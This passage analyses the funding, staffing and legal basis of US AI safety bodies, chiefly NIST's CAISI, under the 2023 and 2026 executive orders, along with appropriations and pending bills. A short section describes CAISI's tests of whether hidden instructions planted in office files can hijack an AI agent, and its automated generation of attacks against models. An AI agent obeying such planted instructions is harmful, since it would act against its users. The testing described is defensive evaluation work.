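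NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. In March 2024, *The Washington Post* reported black mold, repeated blackouts, leaks and minimal staffing at the agency's campuses in Maryland and Colorado, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The newspaper interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, Biden administration officials and others. At the May hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said the conditions were damaging morale and putting some staff "in real danger".

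These problems predated the order. In March 2023, months before Biden signed it, Locascio had described NIST's scientists as working in facilities that were "decaying and flooding every day" (Research Professional News, *National Institute of Standards and Technology director raises concerns*, 2023). A National Academies report had also endorsed a plan to more than triple the agency's construction and maintenance budget (Thomas, *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities*, 2023). Repairs and AI work both needed money from a shrinking budget, and the hiring freeze presumably made it harder to recruit the specialists that model testing requires. The state of the buildings probably did little to delay guidance documents.

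### Which work could NIST absorb?

NIST met most of its deadlines in a year when its budget fell, which is good evidence that an agency can write guidance without extra funding. A few experts can draft a guidance document in several months, and it then needs only occasional revision. Several of the order's documents also built on work NIST had already begun. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had measured what NIST's other programs lost. Locascio's testimony shows that NIST was cutting back, but does not distinguish cuts caused by the order from cuts caused by the smaller appropriation.

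Agencies could also fit grants into their existing budgets fairly easily. NSF launched a $23 million initiative on privacy-enhancing technologies within the 270 days. NSF awards new grants every year, so it can fund new subjects without dismissing anyone. Later in 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for an AI research center, despite its own hiring freeze.

Leftover balances and a one-time award can start a model-testing program but cannot sustain it, because developers keep releasing more capable models, and testers have to examine each one and update their methods. In its FY2027 budget submission, NIST projected that it would publish four evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 with existing funds, or eight if Congress added $16 million for CAISI. An agency that wants money has an incentive to exaggerate the difference, but output plausibly does depend heavily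 on funding. The request included 34 new positions, more equipment and more research contracts, and most of these costs would recur every year.

### After the revocation

When Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, agencies no longer had to complete its remaining tasks. NIST's follow-up report on the global standards plan, for example, was due two days later. The revocation did not withdraw the documents NIST had already published. A new order on January 23 required officials to review actions taken under the old one and to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those that conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025).

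Much of NIST's AI work could continue because Congress had separately required it. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, updated in March 2026, marks the 2023 order as rescinded but lists laws from 2021 and 2022 that still direct NIST to support AI standards, maintain a framework for managing AI risks and establish testbeds.

The order's end affected existing bodies differently, depending on their legal basis. The White House AI Council existed only because of the order and ended with it. The Homeland Security Department could have kept its AI safety board, which rested partly on a statute that lets the secretary create advisory committees, but it dismissed the members of all its advisory committees that month. CAISI and the research resource pilot survived inside agencies with their own statutes and appropriations. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of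 July 2025 directed agencies to expand the research resource, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*.

CAISI's staff were less secure. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) cites February 2025 news reports that NIST planned to dismiss about 500 recently hired or promoted employees, including some at CAISI. NIST's research account shrank from 2,675 positions in FY2025 to 2,450 in FY2026, but its AI program grew from 81 positions to 93.

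## What the 2026 orders asked for and who pays

President Trump's June 2026 order also came without new money, but it gave most of its tasks to security agencies much larger than NIST. The order deals mainly with cybersecurity. It followed the April announcement of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find weaknesses in software on its own. Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it because he worried it would slow American companies in their race with China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He signed it in private on June 2.

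### Nine tasks without a budget

The order gives large roles to two security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, easily confused with CAISI), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian networks. The order does not name a funding source for any task, so the sources below are inferences from each agency's usual work.

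| Task | Lead | Deadline (2026) | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | Budgets of the agencies that run the systems |
| Prioritize the defense of military systems | Defense Department | July 2 | Its cybersecurity budget |
| Issue security directives and widen access to AI security tools | CISA | July 2 | CISA's budget and other agencies' technology budgets |
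| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | July 2 | Existing Treasury and CISA funds, with help from companies |
| Look for usable money in grant programs | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 | Staff time |
| Develop classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Mostly the NSA's budget |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Staff time for the design, probably NSA money for the testing |
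| Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | Salary budgets of the agencies that hire them |
| Prioritize prosecutions of AI-enabled hacking and fraud | Justice Department | None | Existing budget for prosecutors |

The order settles who pays for only one thing, its own publication, which it charges to the Defense Department.

Some of these tasks need little money, because an agency told to "prioritize" something can comply by moving staff from less urgent work. The expensive tasks create a continuing service, such as the clearinghouse or the testing of new models.

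CISA's Binding Operational Directives require civilian agencies to do security work, which the agencies generally have to pay for from their own budgets. For a small agency, such a directive could be an unfunded mandate.

The order also directs CISA to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would fund this expanded help. Access to a model is only part of the cost. A researcher quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* notes that many hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, and would need technical staff to fit the tools into their work.

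### The search for grant money

The order comes closest to a funding provision where it gives the Office of Management and Budget 30 days to determine whether any federal grant programs have "available and relevant funding" for applicants developing AI that detects software vulnerabilities.

This instruction could only redirect existing money. Under the purpose statute, a grant program can fund only work that it already covers. For example, a program for cybersecurity research could probably support a university team building a vulnerability detector, while a program for hospital equipment could not. Any money found would go to outside applicants, so it would not pay for the clearinghouse or CAISI's tests. It is unclear how much money the office found.

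### The clearinghouse

The clearinghouse collects reports of software vulnerabilities, checks them, and helps companies and agencies decide which to fix first. AI tools have greatly increased the number of these reports, and several organizations may find the same flaw at once. Treasury had 30 days to set up the clearinghouse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate hearing that an earlier draft of the order had allowed 90, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

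In its analysis of July 9, 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that the order relied on existing appropriations and that Treasury had not specifically requested FY2027 funds for the clearinghouse. Trump signed the order after sending his budget request to Congress. That timing explains why the original request did not include the money, but a president can later amend a request or ask for a supplemental appropriation.

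The administration presented its reliance on existing money as a strength. When the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, it said partners had built the system with "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". The announcement came 12 days after the deadline, although officials said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports.

Treasury was an unexpected choice to lead this work. At a House hearing, Representative Michael McCaul asked why CISA was not in charge. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI involved "financial gain", FedScoop reported. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) names Treasury as the manager. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*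 (2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would handle daily operations.

Much of the daily work seems to have gone to CISA. CISA and Treasury launched the Gold Eagle software on August 14. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), the software screens incoming reports, removes duplicates, and passes suitable ones to VINCE, the system CISA already used to coordinate vulnerability disclosure. Adding a filter to an existing system is much cheaper than building a new system, which helps explain how the agencies could start within weeks and without an appropriation.

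Running the clearinghouse at scale may cost more. A White House official told reporters that the government would use commercial models, including Mythos, to search for vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether the government or the models' developers will pay for the computing. Gold Eagle also cannot order anyone to repair a flaw, so software companies and the often unpaid maintainers of open-source code still bear the cost of repairs. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to patch first.

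### Secret benchmarks and the 30-day window

The benchmarks measure how well an AI model can carry out cyber operations. If a model passes a threshold, the director of the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says it is not intended to create a licensing system.

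The agencies apparently finished the framework by its August 1 deadline (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), and the White House arranged to discuss it with companies on August 4 (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But it was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). As a result, nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed can judge whether the framework is thorough or what it will cost to run. NIST's documents under the 2023 order, by contrast, were open to public comment.

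The workload may be heavier than the word "voluntary" implies. On June 12, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), also by Conner, argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but these events give developers a clear reason to submit their models. If most of them do, the agencies will need enough testers to avoid delaying releases.

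A short testing window also increases the number of staff needed at any one time. The draft order had allowed 90 days, according to Just Security. If a thorough evaluation takes 200 person-days, about three people could finish it in 90 calendar days. Finishing in 30 days would take nine or ten people, and twice as many if two companies submitted models in the same month. Rosen and O'Brien report that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies give them. Their colleague Theo Bearman recommends longer access, properly resourced evaluators and a role for qualified outside testers, which the order's benchmarking process appears to lack.

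### Is the order an unfunded mandate?

The June 2026 order assigned tasks to federal agencies without new money, so it fits the definition of an unfunded mandate. This matters more for some agencies than for others.

The NSA can probably pay for its share from its existing budget. That budget is secret, and the government publishes only a total for the National Intelligence Program, which covers many agencies and came to $76.5 billion in FY2024. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, put the agency's FY2013 budget request at $10.8 billion. A testing program the size of the UK AISI, which costs roughly $80 million a year, would have taken less than 1% of that. Expanding CAISI to the same size would take about 8% of NIST's main research account.

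This comparison is rough, because the leaked figure is old and most of the NSA's money already has a use. The public cannot check whether the agency has moved any money to AI testing, because the budget details are classified. Members of the congressional intelligence and appropriations committees can see those details but cannot discuss them openly.

CISA is in a weaker position, although it had about $2.9 billion in FY2024, more than twice NIST's main research account. It lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and the administration proposed cutting its budget by almost $500 million for FY2026, so the order gave more work to a shrinking agency. Treasury is a large department, but most of its annual appropriation goes to the Internal Revenue Service and is not available for a clearinghouse. Its cybersecurity staff must also protect Treasury's own networks. Federal News Network's *Treasury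 FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported in late November that the latest incident affected the department's financial crimes unit.

Trump gave the security agencies further AI work on June 5, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs them to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA must also work with companies to protect data centers and AI technology. That work could include joint testing and research, according to the Congressional Research Service. Like an executive order, a memorandum cannot provide money, but the agencies involved are again among the government's best funded.

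The NSA's money helps only with cyber risks, because the order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks. If the NSA took over most of the cyber testing, CAISI could concentrate its $10 million on the other risks, but the order doesn't divide the work this way.

### CAISI's smaller role

The 2023 order made NIST responsible for nine tasks. The June 2026 order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST no task of its own. Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, on the benchmarks and the framework. The NSA's director must consult others before designating a model, but does not have to consult NIST.

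CAISI still had expertise that the lead agencies needed. In June, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected it to have a "meaningful role" in the reviews, and Google, Microsoft and xAI were already working with it on pre-release tests, according to The Next Web. By October, Reuters described CAISI as having a role in the administration's testing framework. It may therefore be doing much of the practical work without controlling the program. The NSA could pay CAISI for that work under the Economy Act, but it is unclear whether it has.

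CAISI also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, its director was hired and fired within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and NIST's director has since led the center on an acting basis, according to ABC News. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to recruit specialists or argue for a larger budget. NIST had already failed to obligate a quarter of its AI money in FY2025, so CAISI may have had trouble using even the money it had.

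CAISI then stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why, but the administration has not given a clear public explanation. Greater secrecy about cyber capabilities might explain some of the change, since the June order made the new benchmarks classified, but CAISI's own tests are unclassified.

The halt could hurt CAISI's chances of receiving more money. NIST had justified its FY2027 request for the center partly with a projected number of published evaluation reports. Without new reports, the appropriations committees have less evidence of what the funding produces. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, still urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

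### Closer to the White House

The White House was already interested in running CAISI before the June order. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the center with him, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarized. They were Michael Kratsios, the head of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

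On September 29, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and CAISI's current name dates from about the same time. The White House presented the order together with an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor their promises. An unmonitored accord costs the government almost nothing, but CAISI would need more staff if it had to check compliance.

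On October 4, Trump announced a new AI body called the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The White House later said he had formally established it. That month he also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal work on the technology. The Force's budget and powers are unclear. If it has its own staff and acts on its own authority, section 1347 might require it to get specific approval from Congress after a year.

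On October 12, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two former officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

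Moving the three officials informally may help the administration, because an informal change in whom they answer to might not trigger the notice to Congress that section 505 requires for a reorganization. If the White House does not repay NIST for their salaries, part of CAISI's small budget will support people who work for the White House.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that political appointees could change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the evaluations. An evaluation that embarrasses a favored company, or clears one the president dislikes, is less credible if the evaluators answer to his staff. The publication halt adds to this concern, although it began before the reported October move, so the new reporting line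 may not have caused it.

Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible because the Office of Management and Budget, which decides what goes into the president's budget request, is part of the president's executive office. Kratsios has also said publicly that CAISI could use more resources, and he is now better placed to argue for them.

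Congress decides CAISI's appropriation, and some members are already asking why its reports have stopped. White House support is therefore likely to help more with the budget request than with the amount Congress approves. So far there is stronger evidence that CAISI has lost independence than that its funding has changed, because its reporting line is different but it still receives $10 million a year.

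The arrangement may change again. Federal News Network reported that in late November the White House was reorganizing how it handles cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up, which could affect the cyber director's office. The FY2028 budget request, due in early 2027, will be the first since CAISI's officials began reporting to the White House. A large increase for the center would be the first solid evidence that the move has helped it financially.

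## What Congress has given CAISI and what the money buys

Congress first funded CAISI in FY2024, and the amount has barely changed since. The usual figure of $10 million a year is a reasonable summary, although it is a maximum. Congress set that maximum for FY2024 and again for FY2026, but set no new amount for FY2025.

### Four budgets

The FY2024 request could not include the center, because NIST (2023) sent it to Congress in March 2023, months before Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute. Senators proposed the first figure in January 2024, when Todd Young and three colleagues asked Senate appropriators for $10 million, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Congress provided "up to" that amount in March. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called it a "down payment", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces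 First-Of-Its-Kind Funding To Establish A U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

The Biden administration then sought much more. For FY2025, NIST (2024) requested an extra $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI, on a base of $35 million. The increase was for the institute and for NIST's other AI research, standards and testing. The request did not divide it between them, so it doesn't show how large the administration wanted the institute to be. Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) nonetheless treated about $50 million as the institute's own, while IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* reported $65 million for AI across the whole Commerce Department.

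NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing in May 2024 that the work would be "very, very tough" without more money for the institute, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). Congress never passed a regular Commerce spending bill for FY2025. A continuing resolution that became law on March 15, 2025 extended the FY2024 funding structure to the end of the year, according to Public Knowledge (2025). NIST then planned to put $10.0 million from its main research account into AI, according to June 2025 slides by NIST's Christopher Szakal. That equals CAISI's first appropriation, but the slides assign the money to AI work in general.

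For FY2026, the Trump administration requested no increase for any NIST program and proposed cutting $125.5 million and 556 positions from NIST's laboratories, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) recommended $6 million for CAISI, and the final agreement raised this to up to $10 million. So in both years that Congress set a sum for CAISI, the president had made no specific request for it.

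| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress provided | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing, because the request predates the center | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement for the FY2024 act |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for all NIST AI work, including the center | No new sum; the FY2024 structure continued | NIST's 2024 budget submission; full-year continuing resolution |
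| 2026 | No increase for any NIST program | Up to $10 million, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | NIST's 2025 budget submission; explanatory statement for the FY2026 act |
| 2027 | $16.1 million more, for a total of about $27 million | Undecided in early December 2026 | NIST's 2026 budget submission |

The table leaves out the $10 million that the Technology Modernization Fund awarded to CAISI in July 2024. NIST's budget documents list transfers for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. NIST reported receiving $5.7 million in FY2024, and its FY2027 budget submission lists another $4.3 million for FY2025. The transfers total exactly $10 million, so they are almost certainly the award. NIST had received all of it before FY2026 began, so the Institute for Progress's figure of about $15 million for that year is right only if CAISI still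 had around $5 million left.

### What "up to" means

The FY2026 explanatory statement sets a floor for NIST's total AI spending ("no less than" $55 million) and a ceiling for CAISI ("up to" $10 million). NIST could follow both instructions by giving CAISI $7 million and spending $48 million on its other AI programs. It could also give CAISI only $2 million, although the committees would probably object. The wording therefore protects NIST's AI research better than it protects CAISI.

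Neither figure is in the act itself. Section 4 gives the explanatory statement "the same effect" on the allocation of funds as a conference committee's joint statement (Congressional Record, 2026). A conference committee is a temporary panel of House and Senate members that reconciles two versions of a bill, and its joint statement explains the result. Such a statement is evidence of what Congress meant, but it is not law. Congressional leaders often negotiate spending bills without a formal conference, so provisions like section 4 give their explanation the standing of a conference statement.

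Agencies still have good reasons to follow it. The FY2026 statement also directs them to comply with the earlier House and Senate committee reports wherever the final agreement does not contradict them (National Academies, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026). The agreement replaced the Senate's $6 million for CAISI, but other instructions in the Senate report could remain in effect. In one, the committee directed NIST to publish "regular unclassified assessments" of AI progress abroad. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the halt in CAISI's publications, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised with the White House as early as June 26.

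The statement also has an indirect legal effect through section 505, which governs reprogramming. The Senate committee defines reprogramming as a change from the purposes set out in the bill and its explanatory statement. Under the committee's version of the rule, an agency must notify Congress before it moves more than $500,000 or 5% of an activity's funds, whichever is less. For a $10 million center, both limits are $500,000. The ceiling would not legally stop NIST from spending $13 million on CAISI, but NIST would violate the act if it did not notify the committees first.

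The committees went further and demanded that agencies get their "prior approval" before cutting or reprogramming the listed programs, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. After *Chadha*, the committees probably cannot enforce this demand as law, but if an agency ignores it, they can respond in the next year's bill.

### The FY2027 request

In April 2026, the Trump administration made the first request for a specific increase in CAISI's funding. NIST asked for $16.053 million on top of a base of $11 million, for a total of about $27 million. It is unclear why the base is $1 million above the FY2026 ceiling.

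In June, Gates and Szakal gave slightly different figures, saying CAISI's budget would grow by $17.0 million, to $28.0 million. The difference is probably due to accounting. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, but the formal request counts $0.9 million of that as an inflation adjustment and only the rest as new work.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models. NIST linked this work to "frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", so the money would also support the administration's political priorities.

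The CAISI increase is the only one in a request that would cut NIST's funding from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. Two-thirds of the cut, $663.2 million, comes from not repeating one-time projects that members of Congress chose for FY2026. The request would also end the $175 million program that helps small manufacturers and reduce much of NIST's own research. Quantum science would lose $29.5 million, biotechnology $20.4 million, and cybersecurity and privacy $4.5 million.

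Some of these cuts could affect CAISI, which tests models for biological and cyber risks and consults experts in NIST's biotechnology and cybersecurity programs. CAISI could gain staff while those experts have less money for their work. Congress can, however, fund the requested increase and reject the cuts.

### Staff, contracts and reports

CAISI does a wide range of work on its present budget. Besides testing security and assessing foreign models, it measures general abilities in programming, reasoning and mathematics, as NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March. To study AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, its staff built a copy of a Google office suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether hidden instructions in the files could hijack an agent. Another system generates attacks automatically, keeping and modifying the ones that work best,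 to measure how much effort it takes to exploit a model.

Partnerships let CAISI do more with its funding. It leads a task force on national security testing whose members include the NSA and the Energy Department. Agreements with three leading AI companies gave it access to models before and after release, and agreements with outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio gave it access to private benchmarks.

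The FY2027 request is the best public evidence of what additional money would buy. It would fund 34 new positions, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for nearly all of the new positions. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much.

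| Part of the $16.053 million increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $5.1 million |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 million |
| Other services from outside the government | $2.1 million |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.9 million |
| Equipment | $1.8 million |
| Everything else, including grants and supplies | $2.1 million |

Less than a third of the increase would pay staff directly. The request has no separate line for computing, which NIST could buy as equipment, as a service or under miscellaneous charges, so it is impossible to tell how much computing the request includes.

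As an illustration, $16.053 million for 34 positions is about $472,000 per position, including computing, contracts and other costs. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would support roughly 21 positions. This estimate depends heavily on how much work NIST does itself. Biden's FY2025 request came to about $1.08 million per position because more than half of it was for grants and research contracts. At that rate, $10 million would support only nine positions. NIST's existing AI program has $56.0 million for 93 positions, or about $602,000 each, and at that rate CAISI could support about 17.

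These are estimates of how many people the money could support, not how many CAISI employs. NIST's March briefing did not include a staff count, and its budget tables combine CAISI with the rest of the AI program. If the illustration is about right, CAISI has around a fifth of NIST's AI positions.

NIST also projected that the increase would raise the number of evaluation reports CAISI publishes in 2027 from four to eight. From 2029, it expected 12 a year with the money and five without. The increase would therefore cost $4 million per additional report in 2027 and about $2.3 million from 2029. These figures overstate the cost of a report because the same money would also pay for unpublished tests and new testing methods.

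Such projections also deserve some skepticism. In its FY2025 request, NIST predicted that without the increase it would evaluate no benchmarks on newly developed AI testbeds through 2029. It did not get the increase, but CAISI still built the test environment for AI agents and published its first results in January 2025. The two measures are not identical, but the prediction of zero seems to have understated what NIST could do without the increase.

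### Is money the limit?

NIST obligated only $38.2 million of its $51.0 million for AI in FY2025, so money was probably not its only limit that year.

Staff losses are an obvious possible cause. NIST had already frozen hiring in 2024, and by May 2025 it had lost about 420 employees through resignation and early retirement programs and cuts to probationary staff, according to Szakal. That was roughly 12% of its workforce. NIST's AI program had 81 positions in FY2025 but only 67 full-time equivalents, a measure of hours worked.

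Unfilled positions explain only part of the unspent money. The FY2027 request implies that a full-time employee costs about $203,000 in salary and benefits. Fourteen unfilled positions would therefore have saved about $2.8 million, less than a quarter of the $12.8 million. NIST's quantum and biotechnology programs had filled about 83% of their positions by this measure, the same as AI, but they obligated 97% and 98% of their money. The three staffing rates are so similar that NIST may have calculated them with a formula, so they are weak evidence about any one program. Still, most of the unspent AI money was probably for contracts, equipment and grants.

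Late approvals may have delayed some of those purchases. The FY2025 continuing resolution became law almost halfway through the fiscal year. On June 11, with less than four months of the fiscal year remaining, Szakal's slides still listed an estimated date for Congress to approve NIST's spending plan. In July, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that Commerce had "failed to provide substantive spending plans". But the same plan included new money for quantum research, and NIST obligated nearly all of its quantum appropriation.

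The cause may therefore have been specific to AI. The administration revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 and gave CAISI a new name and mission in June. Managers had reason to postpone large contracts until they knew what the center was for. AI specialists are also particularly hard to recruit at government salaries. These explanations are guesses, because NIST has not publicly explained the unspent money.

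The published figures also don't show how much of the unspent money belonged to CAISI. If the center's share of the $51.0 million was $10 million, for example, it could have spent all of it, none of it, or any amount in between. The entire unspent amount would have come from NIST's other AI work if CAISI spent its full share, and $2.8 million would have come from that work if CAISI spent nothing.

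Some of the same problems continued in FY2026. Congress passed the year's appropriation in January, and agencies had 45 days to submit their spending plans. In mid-June, Gates and Szakal still listed NIST's plan as under review in the executive branch. NIST had also asked its advisers in March how to recruit AI researchers faster, which suggests that money was not its only problem.

Money is likely to matter more in FY2027. NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million on AI in FY2026, using leftover funds to exceed its $56.0 million appropriation. If it did, most of the leftover money is gone. Its AI spending would then fall to about $57 million without an increase, or reach $73.0 million with the full increase requested for CAISI, 4% more than the FY2026 plan. Across the whole AI program, much of the requested increase would therefore replace leftover funds, though CAISI itself could still grow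 if those funds had gone mainly to other projects. NIST's FY2028 request, expected in early 2027, should show what it actually spent in FY2026.

### What would be enough?

Few people have published an estimate of what CAISI needs. The Institute for Progress estimated a minimum of $26 million a year, based on the cost of the center's assigned tasks. The administration's FY2027 total is close to that, at about $27 million, and came from a list of positions, contracts and equipment.

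The two figures agree, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems. Both rely on much the same tasks, many of them from the administration's AI Action Plan, so they could share the same mistakes. The Institute for Progress also campaigns for more NIST funding. The administration's figure had to pass through the president's budget office, so it reflects what the White House was willing to request in a year of deep cuts and may be lower than CAISI's managers wanted.

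Other supporters of a larger budget have mostly avoided precise figures. In April 2024, more than 80 organizations, companies and universities urged Congress to fund NIST's FY2025 request for AI in full, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). Two years later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, including the Institute for Progress, asked House appropriators to exceed the existing $55 million for AI and $10 million for CAISI, but did not name a new amount. Neither letter includes an independent estimate of how large the budget should be.

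The FY2027 figure may already be out of date because it predates the June 2026 order. If CAISI does much of the testing under that order, $27 million may be too little, but it could go much further if the NSA pays for the cyber evaluations.

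## Whether a founding law secures a budget

Advocates of a founding law for CAISI usually argue that appropriators favor programs authorized by law. They add that an executive order cannot provide this authorization, so a body without a statute will stay underfunded and the next administration can easily close it.

The point about executive orders is correct, but NIST's statutes already cover most of what CAISI does. The point about appropriators is doubtful, because Congress funds many programs without current authorization and underfunds many that have it. A statute does reduce the real risk of closure, though by less than its supporters hope.

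### The 2024 bills

Congress first tried to write the center into law in 2024. That September, the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*). Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House's AI task force. The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, argued that the center's standards could influence AI development worldwide (*Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*).

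The bill would have authorized only $10 million for the center and a supporting consortium, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). It would also have extended from 2027 to 2029 NIST's power to hire critical experts outside the normal process. Congress had already provided up to $10 million for the center that March, so the authorizing committee was following the appropriators. The usual argument assumes that authorization comes first.

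Like any authorization, the bill would not have supplied the money itself. Another bill from the same markup would have authorized $5 million a year for five years for biosecurity work at NIST. CBO (2024) estimated that NIST would spend $23 million of this over the five years if Congress appropriated the money.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a similar bill for the center. The House Science Committee also approved the CREATE AI Act, which would have given the National AI Research Resource a permanent legal basis.

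Neither chamber held a floor vote on any of these bills. Their best remaining chance was the annual defense authorization act. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through that act. But the final defense bill left out the research resource, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). It did not establish the Commerce center either. CBO sent its estimate for H.R. 9497 on December 18, too late to help. All the bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

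The same defense act did establish in law the AI Security Center, which the NSA had opened on its own initiative in 2023. Congress was therefore willing to write an AI body created by the executive branch into law. This center had the advantage of being part of the Defense Department, whose authorization act passes every year.

### The 2026 bills

The bills now before Congress differ widely on money.

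| Proposal | Amount for CAISI | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act (Lieu) | $10 million, for FY2027 only | Introduced in spring 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | $100 million a year, FY2027 to FY2029 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | Approved by House Science, June 25, 2026 |

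Lieu's House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would authorize only the funding CAISI already receives. Even its instruction to establish the center is "subject to the availability of appropriations", the same condition that presidents put in executive orders. The bill also covers the research resource, deepfakes, whistleblowers and job training, so several committees could claim jurisdiction over it.

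The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from February 2026, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. It would give the center 17 functions, including work on detecting AI-generated content and a list of occupations that need AI training. Without a matching appropriation, many of these would become legal duties without funding.

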